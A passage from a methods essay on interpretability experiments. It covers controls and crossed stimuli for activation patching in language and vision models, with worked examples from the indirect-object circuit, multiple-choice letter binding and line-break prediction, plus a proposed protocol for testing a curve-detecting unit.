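The controls that vision scientists use for position, size and surroundings all have counterparts in text:

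- **Token position:** if one name is a single token and its replacement is two, every later word moves by one position, and the experimenter may patch the wrong word. For the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues used only one-token names, places and objects. When they replaced activations with averages, they averaged within each sentence template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.
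- **Prompt length:** a longer prompt moves the critical words further from the start. The experimenter can add the same neutral opening to both prompts, then vary its length separately to see whether length matters.
- **Word frequency:** to test for a feature that detects timepieces, the experimenter can compare "clock" with a rarer word for something else and "sundial" with a more common one. If the effect has the same direction in both comparisons, frequency is unlikely to explain it.
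- **Surrounding sentences:** an added sentence changes the prompt even if its content is irrelevant, so it needs a control sentence of the same form. This is why Wang and colleagues compared a sentence that repeated "Mary" with one that repeated "John". The same pair of words should also appear in several different contexts.

The replacement word also needs checking. Wulff and Cangelosi had a language model propose synonyms and more general terms, then checked them against two databases of word meanings.

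Another useful control is a task that the unit should not affect. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) kept an attention head only if disabling it hurt the target task more than it hurt three matched control tasks. The control can also be part of the same input. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) tested neurons that seemed to make a network fill in a particular cell of a number puzzle. It used 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. Disabling the neurons for one cell lowered the score of that cell's correct digit by 11.4, while the score for the other cell rose by 0.66. Both scores came from the same run on the same board, so general damage to the network can't explain the difference.

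### Separating a name from its position

Wang and colleagues used crossed stimuli to find out what information the S-inhibition heads pass on in the indirect-object circuit. In the prompt "After Mary and John reached the park, John handed a ball to", these heads reduce later heads' attention to "John". They could do this by passing on the name itself ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the second name"). An ordinary pair of prompts can't distinguish these possibilities, because repeating "Mary" instead in the corrupted prompt changes both the repeated name and the position of its first mention.

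They therefore made six sets of donor sentences that varied the two signals independently, and copied the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads from each set into the original run. In the table, the example donors show only the order of the three names, and the last column gives the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" after patching.

| Example donor | Name signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
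|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | original | original | 3.55 |
| Anna, Peter, Peter | unrelated | original | 2.45 |
| John, Mary, Mary | reversed | original | 1.77 |
| John, Mary, John | original | reversed | −0.99 |
| Peter, Anna, Peter | unrelated | reversed | −1.96 |
| Mary, John, Mary | reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

Both signals affect the logit difference, but position has the larger effect. Reversing only the name signal lowers the difference by 1.78, and reversing only the position signal lowers it by 4.54. Reversing both lowers it by 6.71, close to the 6.32 sum of the separate effects, so the interaction effect is only −0.39. An ordinary pair corresponds to the first and last rows of the table, which give the total of 6.71 but not how much comes from each signal.

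Wang and colleagues summarized the results as 2.31·P + 0.99·N. P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and N is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated or reversed name. The formula's average error is about 7% of the original logit difference. All six measured values are higher than predicted, so adding a constant of about 0.28 would reduce the average error to about 3%. The constant may mean that something else favors "Mary" regardless of what these heads signal.

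They then used the same donors to find where the position signal comes from. Patching the duplicate token heads and induction heads from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When the donors had different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% as large.

"Position" could still mean several things. Donors with a longer opening, but the same distance between the two mentions of the repeated name, hardly changed the result (3.57 compared with 3.56), so the signal doesn't depend on how far the names are from the start of the prompt. Wang and colleagues expect that it mainly encodes the distance between the two mentions, but swapping "Mary" and "John" changes both this distance and the order of the names. Adding words between the two mentions would change the distance but not the order.

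### Separating answer letters from answer contents

In an ordinary multiple-choice question, A always labels the first option and B the second, so a signal that seems to represent "the answer is B" may instead represent "the answer is the second option". Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated letter from position in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, using 2,365 school science questions and 100 simple questions about colors. A color question states that an object is white, asks for its color, and offers white, grey, black and brown.

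Wong and colleagues first trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations, to identify the chosen answer. They then shuffled the letters while leaving the option texts in order. In the middle layers, just after the last option, the probes still identified the chosen option's place in the list but no longer its letter. In late layers, near the point where the model answers, they identified the letter but not the place. Without the shuffle, place and letter would have looked like the same signal. The researchers conclude that the models first choose an option and later look up its letter.

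Probes show only what information is present, so the researchers also used patching, with two kinds of corrupted prompt. Both changed the correct answer, for example from A to B. In one, they swapped the correct option's letter with another, so "white" stayed first but became option B. In the other, they swapped the options' contents, so "white" moved to second place, which was labeled B.

They patched the activations at the line break after each option. They matched options either by text, copying the activation after "white" over the one after "white", or by letter, copying the activation after option A over the one after option A. They did this for the whole activation and for a single direction that a probe had associated with correctness. A score of 1 means that patching fully restored the logit of the original answer.

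| Swapped | Matched by | Llama, one direction | Llama, whole activation | Qwen, one direction | Qwen, whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | text | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Letters | letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Contents | text | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Contents | letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

With the single direction, matching by letter always worked better than matching by text. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the correctness signal is linked to the letter, but a mark that only means "this option is correct" would give nearly the same results. "White" is correct in both prompts, so matching by text replaces one "correct" mark with another and nothing should change. Matching by letter puts the "correct" mark on whichever option is now labeled A, so the model should answer A. Only the −0.28 result doesn't fit this explanation.

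The whole activation after an option probably also carries the option's letter, or something that leads to it. When the letters were swapped and the options matched by text, "white" was in the same place in both prompts and only its letter differed. Patching still restored the original answer completely in Llama and by about three quarters in Qwen. This is compatible with a late lookup, since each option could carry its own letter before the model retrieves the chosen option's letter.

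The study also shows the difference between information that is present and information that is used. Just after the last option, probes could read the winner accurately, but patching the directions they relied on had almost no effect there. The same kind of patch had a large effect at the opening bracket just before the answer. The null result after the last option doesn't prove that the signal there is useless, because the model may also retrieve the winner from the line breaks after the individual options.

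Wong and colleagues tested two fairly small models with one prompt format. They didn't examine the effects of option length or order, both of which can influence a model's choice.

### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) seems to come closest to combining a parametric stimulus with patching. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than a picture of the page, so it has to track the number of characters.

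The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. They plotted the average activation of learned features against the number of characters since the last line break. Ten features had smooth tuning curves that peaked at different counts and were wider at higher counts. The average activations for the 150 possible counts lay on a curve, and six directions captured 95% of their variance.

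They tested the link to the output in two ways. Removing the six directions from an early layer greatly worsened predictions when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. They then changed the apparent count at the end of one prompt, where the true count was 42, by setting

a_patched = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here a is the original activation and μ_c is the average activation at count c. They tried a range of values of c, and changing only the six directions was enough to change whether the model started a new line. They also patched the previous token with a count six characters lower, so that the counts at the two tokens were consistent.

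Averaging over many texts removes most differences between donors, but line width remains a confound. A count of 140 can occur only in text at least 140 characters wide, so the average for 140 also contains information about wide lines. This probably works against the expected effect, because a wider line would make a break less likely at a given count. Computing the averages separately for each width would remove the confound.

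### A proposed protocol for a curve unit

The following protocol is a proposal, and nobody seems to have run all of it. It tests the claim that an image classifier detects curves with a particular unit and uses those curves to recognize clocks. The unit is one channel, and the output is the logit for a clock minus the logit for a square object. The experimenter patches the classifier's run on a picture called the *receiver*, which shows a clock with one short stretch of its rim redrawn as a straight line.

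1. **Measure tuning on a crossed grid.** Write down the predicted tuning curve, then draw lines that combine, say, 36 orientations, 8 curvatures, 3 thicknesses and 4 contrasts, which makes 3,456 pictures. Sweep curvature again on the stretch of rim in the clock picture.
2. **Choose donors that differ only in curvature.** Use copies of the receiver in which the same stretch bends by different amounts, including more than the unit prefers. Keep its endpoints, thickness, color and surroundings the same.
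3. **Patch the unit at several levels.** Copy the channel's activations from each donor into the receiver's run. Kadu and colleagues instead set patches at chosen fractions of the way from the clean activation to the donor's. This gives finer steps, but copied activations have the advantage that a real picture produced each of them.
4. **Compare each patch with the matching change in the picture.** For each donor, calculate the stimulus effect Y(donor) − Y(receiver) and the patch effect Y(receiver, patched) − Y(receiver), where Y is the output.
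5. **Add a donor matched on everything except the claimed feature.** Replace the arc with two straight lines that meet at a corner, with the same endpoints, thickness and contrast. Also patch an unrelated channel, since *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends control patches of unrelated states.

Here are invented results that would support the explanation:

| Donor | Unit's activation | Stimulus effect | Patch effect |
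|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (the receiver) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slight bend | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Moderate bend | 8 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Preferred bend | 10 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Excessive bend | 4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Corner | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The patch effect rises and falls with the stimulus effect and is 25% to 30% as large at every level. The patch effect needn't match the stimulus effect, because other curve units probably respond to the same stretch of rim. Testing only the straight line and the excessive bend would have shown a weak effect and missed the peak.

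The opposite patch holds the unit at its value for the straight line while the line is bent, which shows how much of the stimulus effect disappears without the unit's contribution. If this amount differs from the patch effect, the unit's influence depends on the rest of the network.

If the experimenter patches a single number from the corner donor, later layers receive only that number, so any other donor that activates the unit equally must have the same patch effect. The corner then tests the unit's tuning rather than its influence on the output. If the experimenter patches a whole channel or several directions, two donors with the same average activation can have different patch effects, because the activation pattern may carry other information, such as the corner's location.

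These results would count against the explanation:

- **The unit responds as strongly to the corner as to the arc.** It may affect the output, but "detects curves" is the wrong description.
- **The tuning is right, but no patch changes the output, even when the experimenter patches all the similar curve units together.** The unit may detect curves, but there is no evidence that the network uses them for this decision.
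- **The patch effect doesn't follow the stimulus effect.** For example, the output might keep rising as the rim bends beyond the unit's preferred curvature, while the patch effect falls. Other units would then have to explain most of the effect of curvature.
- **The patch effect has the opposite sign.** The unit then works against the decision that it supposedly supports, like the negative name movers.
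- **Patching an unrelated channel by a similar amount has the same effect.** The output may then be reacting to the disturbance rather than to the curve.

A patch effect larger than the stimulus effect is ambiguous, because other units may normally counteract this one, or the patch may have created a combination of activations that no picture produces. If the result is clear, the experimenter should repeat the protocol with other clocks and with round objects such as plates. Language-model researchers have begun similar checks. For example, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior* (2024) tested the indirect-object circuit on variants of the prompts used to find it.

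### Abstract concepts and the lack of white noise

A program can draw a curve with any radius, but nobody knows how to write one that generates text with a chosen amount of honesty. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their approach takes a lot of research time and becomes difficult for concepts that are hard to describe with parameters. Even for character counts, their first attempt with probes and patching made little progress, apparently because they weren't looking for the quantities that the model represented cleanly.

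This is a serious limitation, but the most useful part of the design is crossing the properties, which doesn't require a continuous scale. Suppose a unit seems to detect harmful requests. It might only respond to suspicious words, so the experimenter could write four requests:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| With "forge" | forge a signature | forge a horseshoe |
| Without "forge" | fake a signature | make a horseshoe |

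A unit that detects harm should respond to both requests in the first column, and a unit that detects the word should respond to both in the first row. Each request can also be a donor for any of the others, as in the name-position experiment. The four requests don't separate harm from signatures, so the experimenter needs many such sets on different subjects.

An experimenter could get more than two levels of harmfulness by having several people rate a collection of requests. Ratings are weaker than drawn parameters because they may also depend on length or tone, but the experimenter can select requests with similar length and tone. Some concepts may be too vague to rate. If people can't agree on which of two texts is more honest, for example, the explanation "this unit detects honesty" probably can't be tested.

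Language also has no obvious counterpart to white noise, but random words can work well for units that don't depend on meaning. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Two of the circuit's heads attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current one, as induction heads should. The sequences had no grammar or topic that could have explained this attention pattern.

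For units that do depend on meaning, the experimenter can choose alternative wordings in advance and randomize among them. For example, a prompt with ten positions and two possible words at each has 1,024 versions. At each position, the average response with one word minus the average with the other estimates the effect of using the first word instead of the second. The same responses show how the effect of one choice depends on the others. The experiment can't reveal the effect of a property that is the same in all the alternatives. White noise doesn't require choosing alternatives in advance, but Borji and Lin's results suggest that it often reveals little about networks trained on photographs.
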